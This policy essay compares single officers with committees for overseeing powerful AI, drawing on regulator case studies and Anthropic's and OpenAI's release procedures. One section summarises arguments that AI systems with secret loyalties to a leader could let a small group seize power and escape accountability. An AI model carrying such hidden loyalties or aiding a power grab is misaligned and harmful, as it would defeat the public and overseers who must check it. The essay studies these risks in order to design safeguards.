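Bergman and Fredén's *Collegiality and efficiency in bureaucracy* (2022) comes closest to a test. They conclude that regulators with authority concentrated in one person perform better than more collegial ones when the regulated firms' interests are aligned. Their tentative explanation is that concentrated leadership reduces the risk of capture. This fits Sitaraman and Dobkin's suggestion, but performance is only an indirect sign of capture, and a single leader might perform better for other reasons, such as faster decisions.

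The condition about aligned interests is plausible. When firms want different things, each has a reason to expose a regulator who favours a rival. AI companies sometimes do want different things, as when one wants a competitor's release delayed. They are more likely to agree about the cost of testing they must all pay for, and by this reasoning a committee would be at greater risk of capture on that issue.

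The evidence suggests that commissions are poorly protected from political patrons. *The Independent Agency Myth* (2023) draws on surveys of 554 political appointees and 4,776 career executives under two very different administrations. It finds that staggered terms, party balance and limits on dismissal neither produced nonpartisan expertise nor shielded agencies from presidential control. The surveys record officials' perceptions, but officials are well placed to notice who controls their agencies.

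Single directors do not have a better record. In an abstract in Public Citizen's *What is the optimal structure for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau?*, law professor Jolina Cuaresma argues that the bureau's structure was meant to insulate it from politics but politicised it instead. The bureau's sharp changes of direction under successive directors are consistent with her argument. Neither a single director nor a group seems to offer much protection against a determined president.

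### An office worth seizing

So far the overseer has been somebody whom others want to influence. If AI becomes powerful enough, people may want the office for themselves.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy. Anyone attempting this used to need help from many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. That check weakens if AI systems can do the work of these people. The danger is greatest where AI systems are loyal to an institution's leader instead of its rules, where their developers have given them secret loyalties, or where a few people have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

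A serious objection to giving one person authority over powerful AI is that an overseer who controls access to the best systems could use them to avoid being held to account. Dismissal, censure and prosecution might then all fail together. The prospect of escaping accountability would also attract the wrong candidates. *the main impact from automated ai production concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that concentrating influence raises the incentives for corruption and power struggles, and that even a wise leader is a single point of failure.

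The objection applies much more strongly to some powers than to others. A safety officer who can only block a release cannot use the model for anything, so an ambitious person gains fairly little by capturing her. An official who can direct what the systems do, or decide who may use them in secret, is far more dangerous. A single accountable overseer could hold the first kind of power, while several people would have to agree before anyone exercised the second.

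Weak oversight is also risky, because the leaders of AI companies are among the people Davidson and colleagues worry about, and an overseer with too little authority could not stop them. Dividing oversight so widely that nobody can act would protect the public from the overseer but leave it exposed to the company.

A group offers some protection against a seizure of power, even though its votes can be cheap to buy in Dal Bó's model. A plot has to stay secret, and one member who knows about it and objects may be enough to expose it. This works only if members have access to the same information and owe their positions to different people. Two boards that share many members, as OpenAI's do, add less protection than two boards with separate members would.

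Davidson and colleagues emphasize spreading access to AI more than the size of a committee. They recommend that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several independent parties, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Hadshar has since questioned whether existing checks and balances will be enough. According to Qureshi's account of a podcast interview, she said that these checks evolved over centuries to work at human speeds, and that someone with a vast AI workforce might get around them. A committee that meets once a month would be a weak check on such a person unless the systems were built so that they could not be used without its approval.

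## Responsiveness: speed, deadlock and the record of regulators

A committee that meets once a month may be too slow to respond to ordinary emergencies or attempts to seize power. But responsiveness also means paying attention to the people affected, and speed can conflict with that.

Suppose a researcher reports a way to make a released AI model give useful help with a pathogen. If the flaw is real, leaving the model available does 10 units of harm a day. Shutting it down does 4 units of harm a day to its users, because hospitals and small businesses have come to depend on it. Immediate shutdown is then better if the chance that the flaw is real is above 40%. If shutdown would instead do users 9 units of harm a day, the chance would have to be above 90%. The overseer can find out which figure is right only by asking the users, which could take weeks to do properly. She must either guess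 at the interests of people she has not heard from or risk letting the harm continue while she consults them.

People usually expect a sole head to be faster and a group to be more attentive. The expectation about speed has more support. Blinder and Morgan, for instance, were sure that their groups of students took longer by the clock than individuals did, though a sole head can be fast only if she is available. The expectation about attentiveness is weak, because a group hears from the people affected only if its members know them or consult them, and a sole head can hold hearings too.

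### Finding enough people in an emergency

Suppose that each overseer is reachable within an hour 80% of the time, independently of the others.

| Who must be reachable | Chance |
|---|---|
| The only officer | 80% |
| The officer or her deputy | 96% |
| Any three of five members | 94% |
| All three remaining members, if two of the five seats are vacant | 51% |
| All five members | 33% |

A full five-member committee with a quorum of three is more likely to be available than a sole officer without a deputy. With two vacancies it is less likely to be available than the officer, because all three remaining members must attend, and with a third vacancy it cannot act. Appointing a deputy would improve the sole officer's availability more than any plausible change in her own habits.

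A committee with enough members present may still deadlock because too few agree. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, of which one party may hold at most three, and needs four votes to open an investigation, so none opens if the parties disagree. Congress arguably wanted this because it stops either party from using election law against the other. When an AI oversight committee deadlocks, a new model stays off the market if release needs the committee's approval, but a dangerous model stays available if withdrawal needs a majority.

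### American boards without a quorum

Losing a quorum is worse than deadlock, because the body cannot decide even cases everyone would agree on. Three American boards lost their quorums in 2025 after President Trump dismissed some of their members.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) decides disputes between employers and workers. In January 2025 the president dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, whose term ran until 2028, leaving the board with two members when the law requires three. At about the same time, he dismissed two members of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work (*NLRB Leadership in Flux*, 2025). The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, fell to one member after he dismissed one of its two Democrats and the other retired.

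| | NLRB | EEOC | MSPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members needed | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Quorum lost | January 2025 | January 2025 | Spring 2025 |
| Quorum regained | December 2025 | October 2025 | October 2025 |
| Work that stopped | Final rulings on unfair labour practices and disputed union elections | New rules and guidance, and probably new investigations of systemic discrimination | Final rulings on appeals |
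| Work that continued | Rulings by the agency's judges | Existing investigations and lawsuits | Initial rulings by the agency's judges |

According to the law firm Wyatt, courts twice reinstated Wilcox, briefly restoring the National Labor Relations Board's quorum, before the Supreme Court stayed the second order. The chair's term expired in August, leaving the board with one member.

By October 2025, 500 cases were waiting for the NLRB, according to Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Staff Exodus Hinders Board From Digging Out of Backlog*. The MSPB had built up an earlier backlog of 3,800 cases when it lacked a quorum from 2017 to 2022, according to a post on Notice & Comment, and a lawyer told Bloomberg Government that some of them sat untouched for five years. After the president took office, the MSPB received more than 11,000 new cases, more than twice as many as in all of fiscal year 2024.

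A stoppage like this favours whoever benefits from delay. The NLRB's judges were still deciding cases, but the loser could appeal to a board that could not hear the appeal. Lauren McFerran, a former chair, told the news outlet NOTUS that anyone who wanted to "can get that case stuck". Federal employees faced a further problem, because the government's lawyers argued that employees had to take their disputes to the MSPB and not to a court. An AI company ordered to withdraw a model could delay in the same way if an appeal suspended the order and the appeal board had too few members to meet.

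Dismissing a sole head does not usually stop an agency in this way. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets the president fill most vacant senior posts with an acting official, but not seats on the boards that run independent agencies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau therefore always had someone with the power to decide. This kept the bureau able to act but did not make it more attentive to borrowers, and in 2026 the person in charge did not think it should exist in its current form.

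The Federal Trade Commission kept operating after losing its Democrats in March 2025, because its rules define a quorum as a majority of the members in office, not of all five seats. That rule prevents paralysis, but it also allows a president to shrink a commission to one or two allies who can exercise all of its powers. Under a fixed quorum, the same purge can leave the agency unable to act, which makes it less useful to a president unless he wants the agency to do nothing.

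The NLRB also shows that a quorum may not be enough to change policy. According to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Board Chair's Term Ending Means an NLRB of One for Now*, the board by custom overturns its own precedents only with three votes in favour. With three members in office, one dissenter could therefore preserve every precedent if the other two followed the custom.

### Britain: an absent commissioner

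A regulator led by one person can fail when that person is absent, overloaded or attached to one view. Three countries have recently replaced such a regulator with a group or considered doing so, and each case involves at least one of these problems.

Britain's Information Commissioner enforced data protection law, which covers the personal data that companies use to train and run AI systems. From 1984 the law gave all of the regulator's powers to the commissioner alone, an arrangement called a corporation sole. The commissioner had a management board only because he had chosen to set one up, according to *Decision making structure*, a document from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

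In 2022 the UK government decided to replace the commissioner with a statutory board. It argued that the existing model could lead to a lack of "diversity, challenge and scrutiny", that the regulator had grown greatly in size and importance, and that most other British regulators already had boards. The people it consulted were divided. Some opponents saw nothing wrong with the existing model, and others feared the change would weaken the regulator's independence.

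The government replied that spreading powers over a board should increase independence. That reply is not very convincing by itself, since ministers appoint the board's non-executive members. The argument that a board provides stronger challenge is better, because a board member can vote against a colleague, whereas a commissioner who has all the powers can ignore advisers who challenge him.

Parliament passed the change in 2025, but before it took effect, the commissioner, John Edwards, voluntarily stepped back on 26 February 2026 while an independent investigator looked into a workplace matter concerning him. On 10 June the investigation concluded that he had a case to answer, which is not a finding of wrongdoing. His reserved powers then passed to a deputy, Paul Arnold, and Edwards resigned on 19 June (ICO, 2026).

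The office had no active commissioner for 216 days, from 26 February until a new body replaced it on 30 September. It kept working throughout, mainly because the Data Protection Act 2018 has deputies take over if the commissioner is unable to act or the post is vacant. The NLRB, by contrast, was largely paralysed for most of a year. A fallback like the office's is easy to provide, and any AI safety officer with the sole power to stop a release ought to have one.

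The arrangement worked less well for accountability. Until 10 June Edwards was still commissioner and available if needed, but other people made decisions under a scheme of delegation. The one person the public could blame was therefore not doing most of the work.

The ICO also had little power over its own head. He answered to Parliament and was not its employee, so a government department had to decide what happened after the investigation. In *Senior Independent Director's report*, Wood describes the management board she sat on as only advisory. She expected a statutory board to make it easier to protect staff quickly in similar circumstances. That seems right, although Parliament could also have kept a single commissioner and given someone the power to suspend him.

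In a parliamentary debate on 4 March 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Draft Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026), opposition member Lincoln Jopp asked whether the new board would expand or reduce the commissioner's personal accountability. The minister, Ian Murray, thought it would do neither and described the head's role as exactly the same. This is difficult to reconcile with the law. The old commissioner held every power alone, while the members of the new body have "collective responsibility for decisions", according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), an announcement by DCMS, the department that sponsors the body.

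The new Information Commission took over on 30 September 2026 with seven non-executive members and Arnold as interim chief executive. The government was still recruiting a chair. On 26 November it launched a review of the regulator's culture, accountability and governance, which should report in early 2027 (DCMS, *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched*, 2026). After two months, there is no useful evidence on whether the board decides faster or better than a single commissioner did.

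### Ireland: too much work for one person

Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads many investigations on behalf of the whole European Union because Google, Meta, Apple and other technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. It had a single commissioner until February 2024. Reuters reported in 2022 that critics complained of its long, plodding investigations.

The law had allowed up to three commissioners since 2018. In 2022 the government decided to appoint two more, citing the growing workload and the complexity of investigations. The Business Post's *Two extra commissioners to be appointed to DPC* reports that the government was also under pressure from abroad and that a parliamentary committee had recommended the change. The existing commissioner, Helen Dixon, was to become chair.

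Dixon left before that happened. Two new commissioners took over in February 2024, and a third, Niamh Sweeney, started on 13 October 2025, according to the Irish Department of Justice's *Minister Jim O'Callaghan announces appointment of a third Commissioner for Data Protection* (2025). Filling the three seats therefore took about three years, during which the regulator had one commissioner and then two. Two commissioners share the work but can also tie, unless one has a casting vote.

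Adding commissioners relieves overload only if they divide the work. Suppose a regulator makes 120 major decisions a year and each file takes two days to read. A sole commissioner needs 240 days, which is more than a working year. If three commissioners take 40 files each, they each need 80 days. But if all three must read every file, each still needs 240 days.

As a compromise, one member could read each file fully while the other two spend half a day on it, which would take each member 120 days. The other two might still catch some of the lead member's misreadings, but they may rely too heavily on that member. The more the members divide the work to gain speed, the more the regulator resembles three sole heads, each responsible for a separate subject.

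No published comparison shows whether Irish investigations became faster. The regulator imposed over €3.5 billion in fines between May 2018 and the end of 2024, and it had one commissioner for all but the last ten months. A sole commissioner was evidently able to impose very large penalties, so the complaint about slowness was about more than weak enforcement.

Sweeney's appointment is also relevant to regulatory capture, because she had been a director of public policy at WhatsApp, which Meta owns. Her experience may help the regulator understand the companies it oversees. If it biased her, two other commissioners could outvote her, which would be impossible if she were the sole commissioner.

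The department's announcement said that from 2026 the restructured regulator would supervise certain high-risk AI systems, including some that the police use and some that identify people by their faces or other bodily features.

### Australia: one commissioner for ten years

Julie Inman Grant, who marked ten years as Australia's eSafety Commissioner in November 2026, regulates online harms, and her work increasingly concerns AI. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports her argument that regulators need the power to examine AI systems independently, because companies' assurances cannot show whether their safeguards work.

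A commissioner who stays for ten years gives companies time to learn her standards, which makes her decisions more predictable. It also means that any blind spot she has may last ten years. This is a general risk of having a single commissioner, and an outsider would find it hard to tell a blind spot from justified firmness.

An independent review by Delia Rickard, published in early 2025 as the Australian Government's *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021*, recommended replacing the commissioner with a commission. One of its chapter headings includes the phrase "better decision-making in an increasingly complex environment". Kallenbach, Levitan and Richardson (2025), in *Online Safety Act 2021*, a summary for a law firm's clients, compare the proposed body to Australia's competition regulator, which also has several members. They say the review also recommended giving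 the new commission more power, including fines of up to A$10 million.

Giving a regulator more members and more power at the same time makes some sense. The larger the penalties one person can impose, the more harm a mistake or an abuse of office would do, and the stronger the case for requiring colleagues to agree. But making both changes at once would make it harder to judge the new structure afterwards, because any improvement might come from the new powers rather than the extra members.

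The government responded to the review in April 2026 but had not made the change by the autumn. In October, *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) still described a multi-member body as a possibility, linked to a bill that would give online platforms a "digital duty of care". McConvey wrote that Inman Grant, who was by then leaving the post, had done most of the work of implementing and enforcing the country's online safety laws. A Senate committee reported on the bill in November. Any new duty would add to her successor's work.

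### What the American performance scores show

All three governments or their reviewers expected a group to perform better, but none could point to much evidence. The best statistical comparison is a 2022 study of US federal programmes, which used scores the White House budget office gave them under President George W. Bush.

Officials answered 25 to 30 questions about each programme and gave it a score from 0 to 100. The programme's results counted for half of the score, its purpose and its management for 20% each, and its planning for 10%. Of the 1,016 programmes in the study, 75 belonged to commissions and most of the other 941 belonged to departments under a single head.

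| | Single-headed agencies | Commissions |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66.3 | 74.4 |
| Average score, research programmes | 73.4 | 90.4 |
| Average score, all other programmes | 65.5 | 71.7 |
| Rated "effective", the top grade | 17% | 49% |
| Rated "results not demonstrated" | 17% | 21% |

Commissions scored about 8 points higher than departments, but part of the gap arose because they ran different kinds of programme. Departments ran most of the grant programmes, which tended to score badly because the money passes through many other organisations. Controlling for research and the two main types of grant reduced the gap to 5.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 9.8). That model explained only about 9% of the variation in scores, so a programme's success depends mostly on other factors.

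A separate analysis of each part of the score added controls such as the programme's budget, the agency's political leaning and whether a career official managed the programme. Commissions scored 9.5 points higher on results, but had no statistically significant advantage on purpose, planning or management. Their odds of receiving the top grade were about five times as high.

The study also tried to separate the number of leaders from independence, two things that other comparisons often confuse. Among agencies that were not commissions, more independence from the president was not associated with higher scores. This suggests that having several leaders mattered more than protection from the president. The author tentatively suggests that colleagues with different views help one another avoid groupthink.

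Two presidential reviews, in 1937 and 1971, concluded that agencies with single heads generally perform better than commissions. The reviews had little systematic evidence, and their conclusions suited the presidents who had asked for them. The study's scores contradict those conclusions, and it found no type of programme in which commissions did significantly worse.

The study also does not establish that commissions are generally better. Their advantage was concentrated in research and in services that federal employees provide directly. The research result depends heavily on the National Science Foundation, where ten of eleven rated programmes got the top grade. The foundation is a mixed case because it has both a board of 25 and a director who runs it day to day. Congress may also have given vaguer or more difficult programmes to departments, which would lower the departments' scores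 for reasons unrelated to leadership.

For AI oversight, the more important limitation is that commissions showed no particular advantage in the 23 regulatory programmes they ran. The scores also did not measure how quickly an agency reacted to an emergency, and the study could not properly test the author's initial suggestion that single heads might do better at tasks that need speed and decisiveness.

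### California's proposed Board of Frontier Models

Legislators have had to choose a form of AI oversight without a track record to guide them. In California, they changed their minds while the bill was still in the legislature.

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to regulate the most expensive AI models. His original version would have created a Frontier Model Division inside California's technology department to receive developers' safety certifications and incident reports and to issue guidance. Such a division is a conventional government office, with staff who work under a head and can respond to a report the day it arrives.

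A later version added a five-member Board of Frontier Models to supervise the division. In August 2024 legislators removed the division and enlarged the board to nine members. The governor would have appointed five of them, including people from the open-source community, people from the AI industry, and experts in weapons and cybersecurity. The leaders of the two legislative chambers would have chosen the other four.

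Under the final bill, an existing state agency would have drafted regulations, including updates to the definition of covered models, and the board would have had to approve them. The attorney general, a single elected official, would have taken developers to court.

This split gives each form a reasonable task. Defining which models the law covers affects many people and can usually wait a few months, so it suits a board with varied members. Stopping an imminent danger cannot wait, and an attorney general can go to court without first assembling nine people. But removing the division also removed the staff whose only job would have been to follow these models, so the attorney general might have been slow to learn of a problem.

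Vacancies could also have stopped the board from acting. If it had followed the usual rule that a majority of seats makes a quorum, it would have needed five members present. The legislature would have appointed only four, so a governor who disliked the law could have blocked any change to the rules by leaving the other five seats empty. Being unable to update the rules is a serious problem with AI, because a threshold based on the computing power used in training goes out of date as developers learn to train more capable models with less.

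Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it selected models by their size and cost instead of the risk of their uses, so the veto is weak evidence about the merits of the board. SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025, created no such body. Developers report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the attorney general enforces the law.

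### How the European Union divides the work

The European Union's AI Act divides oversight partly by type of product. The European Commission, the EU's executive, oversees general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. National authorities oversee most finished AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants.

| Body | Who decides | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission officials under one head, with the Commission formally responsible | Investigates general-purpose models, and prepares fines and orders to restrict or withdraw them |
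| AI Board | One representative of each member state | Advises and coordinates, but cannot approve or block a model |
| National authorities | Varies by country | Inspect AI systems and order companies to correct or withdraw them |

The Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The AI Board, which represents the 27 member states, only advises, so the Commission can act against a model without their governments' agreement. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. For these models, the EU has placed the power to act largely in one body and let several groups inform it.

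It is less clear who would answer for a bad decision. The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal identity, and the Commission is a collective body with one member from each country. The European Parliament can force the Commission to resign, but only as a whole, which is too drastic a response to one mistaken judgement about an AI model. In practice, accountability probably depends on whether Parliament questions the responsible commissioner and officials closely and in public.

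For finished systems, the Act lets one country move first and the others object later. A national authority that finds a dangerous system can give the company at most 15 working days to correct or withdraw it. If the company does not comply, the authority can provisionally ban the system in its own country and must notify the Commission and the other member states. They normally have three months to object. If any of them does, the Commission must decide within six months of the notification whether the ban was justified.

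When one country's authority acts first, people there get protection within weeks, and companies and other governments can still contest the decision. This is a sensible way to handle the conflict between speed and attention. But if only one small authority notices the danger, people elsewhere may have to wait until their own authorities act. Authorities also differ in staff and expertise, and the technical standards meant to help them judge high-risk systems are late.

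The division is hardest to apply when a fault could lie in either the model or the product built on it. Suppose a German company sells a recruitment program based on an American developer's model, and the program systematically ranks older applicants lower. The German authority oversees the program and the AI Office oversees the model. If the authority cannot finish its investigation without information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The office then has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. During that time, each can reasonably wait for the other while the program continues to rank applicants.

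## Safety officers and advisory groups inside AI companies

By the time a regulator can inspect a new AI model, people inside the company that built it have usually decided whether it is safe enough to use. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and the chief executive must both approve that decision, while at OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only advises the person who makes it.

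The two companies' safety frameworks describe how people are supposed to decide, which may differ from what they do under pressure.

### A release decision at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, centers the decision on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers all the models Anthropic has released and some used only internally. In it, the company must explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks.

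1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.

2. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.

3. The chief executive and the RSO read the report and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead.

4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the directors.

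The fourth step normally just keeps the board and the trust informed. But they must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk. For example, Anthropic might argue that releasing a new model that could help someone make a pathogen would add little to the danger, because a rival already sells a model that gives the same help.

An extra check makes sense here, because every developer can make the same argument by pointing at the others. But somebody first has to decide whether the argument played a "major role". The RSO makes the judgement calls in interpreting the policy, so she may be the one who decides whether her own decision needs the board's approval.

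A second gap is that the policy doesn't specify whether the board and the trust must approve a release that relies on marginal risk but falls between two Risk Reports. Anthropic doesn't write a Risk Report for every release, but it publishes a separate analysis of a new model's risks if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. The RSO's general duties include approving release decisions.

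Anthropic requires outside review of a report only when the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and also leaves out information that an outside expert would need. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand a review in other cases, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism could arrive after the model is in use. Anthropic intends to work towards having the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

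### A release decision at OpenAI

OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in December 2023, in the first version of its safety framework. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines the group's current role.

1. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities in three areas, which are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI systems without human help. They send the results to the SAG.

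2. The SAG judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of ability in any of them. It can ask for more research first.

3. If the model has reached one of those levels, staff report on the safeguards. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards.

4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains.

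The company's leaders can also decide without the SAG, so the SAG cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It does not change who makes release decisions, and for details it refers readers to an earlier framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

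The newer document covers a wider range of harms. It includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also adds another collective body, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, who oversee these risks for European purposes.

These arrangements may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* because its models were approaching or reaching the highest danger levels in the document, most of which dates from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

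### Where the procedures differ

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision | The chief executive and the RSO together | The chief executive or a designated person |
| Can the chief executive go ahead over the reviewer's objection? | Apparently not | Yes |
| Who appoints the reviewer | The policy has no rule | The company's leaders, for one-year terms |
| Who must approve an argument from rivals' risks | The board and the LTBT | The company's leaders |
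| Who approves changes to the framework | The board, after consulting the LTBT | The company's leaders, after a recommendation from the SAG |

The second row matters most for the number of errors. Suppose a chief executive and a reviewer each approve 20% of dangerous models and refuse 20% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, as at Anthropic, the company releases 4% of dangerous models and holds back 36% of safe ones.

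At OpenAI the error rates depend on how the chief executive treats the SAG's advice. If he always follows it, both rates are 20%. If he accepts every favourable recommendation but overrules an unfavourable one whenever he thinks the model is safe, the company approves 36% of dangerous models and holds back 4% of safe ones. The way a company combines the same two opinions can therefore make wrong approvals nine times as common. The real gap is probably smaller, because in both companies the two sides read much the same evidence and are likely to share some mistakes.

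OpenAI's leaders may relax safeguards in response to a competitor's dangerous release only if they judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. They must also announce the change and keep their safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's, which mainly require more explanation and more signatures when the company makes its own marginal-risk argument. But at OpenAI, the people who want to relax the safeguards also judge whether they have met the conditions.

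### Who would answer for a bad release

If Anthropic released a model that caused a disaster, an inquiry would start with the two people who had to approve the release. Either could have stopped it by refusing, so neither could claim that their own approval didn't matter because the other had also approved. A wrong refusal would be harder to trace to one of them, because the policy requires them to share their decision but not to record who opposed the release.

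The extra approvals in the marginal-risk case make it harder to trace blame. They add two collective bodies, the board and the trust, to a decision in which the company accepts a danger partly because others have accepted it. The approvals may still be worthwhile, since either body might refuse. But if both approved based on a report that the RSO had already endorsed, each of the four parties could blame the others.

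OpenAI's framework is clearer about the final decision, because it gives one person the job of accepting the remaining risk. Letting that person designate someone else to decide weakens this, because delegating a decision can shift most of the blame, as it did in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment.

The members of the SAG are responsible for the quality of their advice. They are at fault if they missed an obvious flaw in the tests, even though somebody else approved the release. If they warned against the release and the chief executive went ahead, the fault is his. OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasoning, so internal investigators could usually tell which of these happened.

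An outsider might not be able to tell whether OpenAI released a model against the advice of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing its test results and its reasons for going ahead, but its Preparedness Framework doesn't require it to reveal that the SAG advised against release. Employees can ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendation. Publishing each recommendation, with dangerous details removed, would make it much harder for the SAG and the chief executive to shift responsibility onto each other.

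The SAG also decides a few matters itself. It has the final say on whether the framework applies to a model when this is unclear. If it wrongly decides that the framework does not apply, there might be no report, and the chief executive might receive no recommendation. The SAG should be fully accountable for that decision, although outsiders are unlikely to hear of it.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes a named person answerable to a regulator, as British banks must under the Senior Managers Regime. The *Frontier Governance Framework* makes two OpenAI companies, one American and one Irish, responsible for complying with the law, and does not name a person. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but her duties come from company policy, so a regulator could not fine her for neglecting them the way one fined Carlos Abarca.

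### Predicting what the companies will do

OpenAI's decisions look easier to predict, because its framework ties specific consequences to specific levels of ability. A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical level in hacking, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI had to apply that rule in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a milder response than the halt to work on Astra that a rival would have expected from reading the rule literally. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it continued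 with smaller ones. According to Axios, a significant number of research projects involving Astra also stopped until they could meet a tougher security standard.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release. Whether all this amounted to a halt is debatable. The response required sacrifices, and the leaders who chose it had the power to do less, but outsiders could not have predicted it from the framework. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but the model reached it before the update.

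Anthropic's decisions may be even harder to predict, because its policy now relies more on judgement. Earlier versions listed the safeguards a model would need at each level of ability, and implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put them in place. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February 2026 rewrite removed that implied commitment. The rewrite also moved the most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow on its own.

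They first reacted negatively, mainly because the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after a closer look. The old policy let the company relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them, so the promise was weaker than many people thought. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They conclude that an honest policy is better than a strict one that the company would not follow.

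That seems right, but outsiders now have less basis for judging whether a company has kept its promise. They can catch a company breaking a promise to pause at a known level, but a company that promises to explain why the benefits outweigh the risks can nearly always produce an explanation.

The definitions have also kept changing. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached its existing threshold for automating AI research. It replaced the threshold that month, clarified the new one in April and revised it again in July. These changes may well be improvements, since nobody has much experience measuring this capability, but three changes in five months make the threshold a poor guide to the next decision.

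An earlier revision shows on a small scale how a company can change a rule it has broken. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the short deadline encouraged rushed work. The explanation is plausible and Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but a regulated company would have had to persuade someone else to change the deadline.

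### Pressure on the reviewers

The RSO and the SAG each work for the company whose models they review, so the most likely form of capture is pressure from executives who want to release a model.

The SAG has little protection against this. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one year at a time and decide whether to reappoint them, so they can remove a member who opposes too many releases by letting her term expire. The leaders also choose the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. If four of five members opposed a release and the chair favoured it, the SAG could apparently still recommend it, so an executive who wanted a favourable recommendation would need to win over only the chair. Although the SAG discusses models as a group, it therefore works much like a single adviser when it reaches a conclusion.

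The framework also asks the SAG to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is a reasonable way to avoid pointless delays, but it gives an executive a ready objection to any demand that would postpone a launch.

The RSO has a stronger position on paper, because the policy gives nobody the power to overrule her refusal. But the policy has no rules on who appoints or dismisses her, how long she serves, or whether she can hold another senior post at the same time. Without such rules, she may lose her veto after using it once.

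Anthropic has more detailed rules for complaints than OpenAI. The RSO receives reports that the company has broken its policy, which creates a conflict of interest when a report concerns a decision she approved. Staff can therefore send a report, anonymously if they wish, to at least one executive who doesn't work under her. At least one board member must receive any complaint about the RSO herself. The board also gets a quarterly update on all reports, whether or not the company finds them justified. At OpenAI, employees can report suspected violations under a general policy on raising concerns, but the framework has no separate route for complaints about the SAG.

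A second protection at Anthropic is that many employees see the evidence. At least 200 must receive the full Risk Report, and ordinary staff get a version with minimal cuts. A bad test result is harder to suppress when 200 colleagues have read it. Until July 2026, all staff with normal security clearance received the full version. Anthropic narrowed the group because, as the company grew, some of the information became too sensitive to share so widely.

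Around once a year, an outside организation also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Williams and Freund point out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its published reports. They suggest that Anthropic could require the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. This would be a useful check on a captured RSO. It would not help much against pressures on the whole company, because the board also approves changes to the policy and the implied promise to pause disappeared anyway.

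### What SaferAI's scores measure

In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. It scored each one against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The median score for governance was 20%.

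Some companies did much better on individual criteria:

| Company | What SaferAI was looking for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A named officer responsible for risk | 75% |
| OpenAI | A committee that advises management on risk | 90% |
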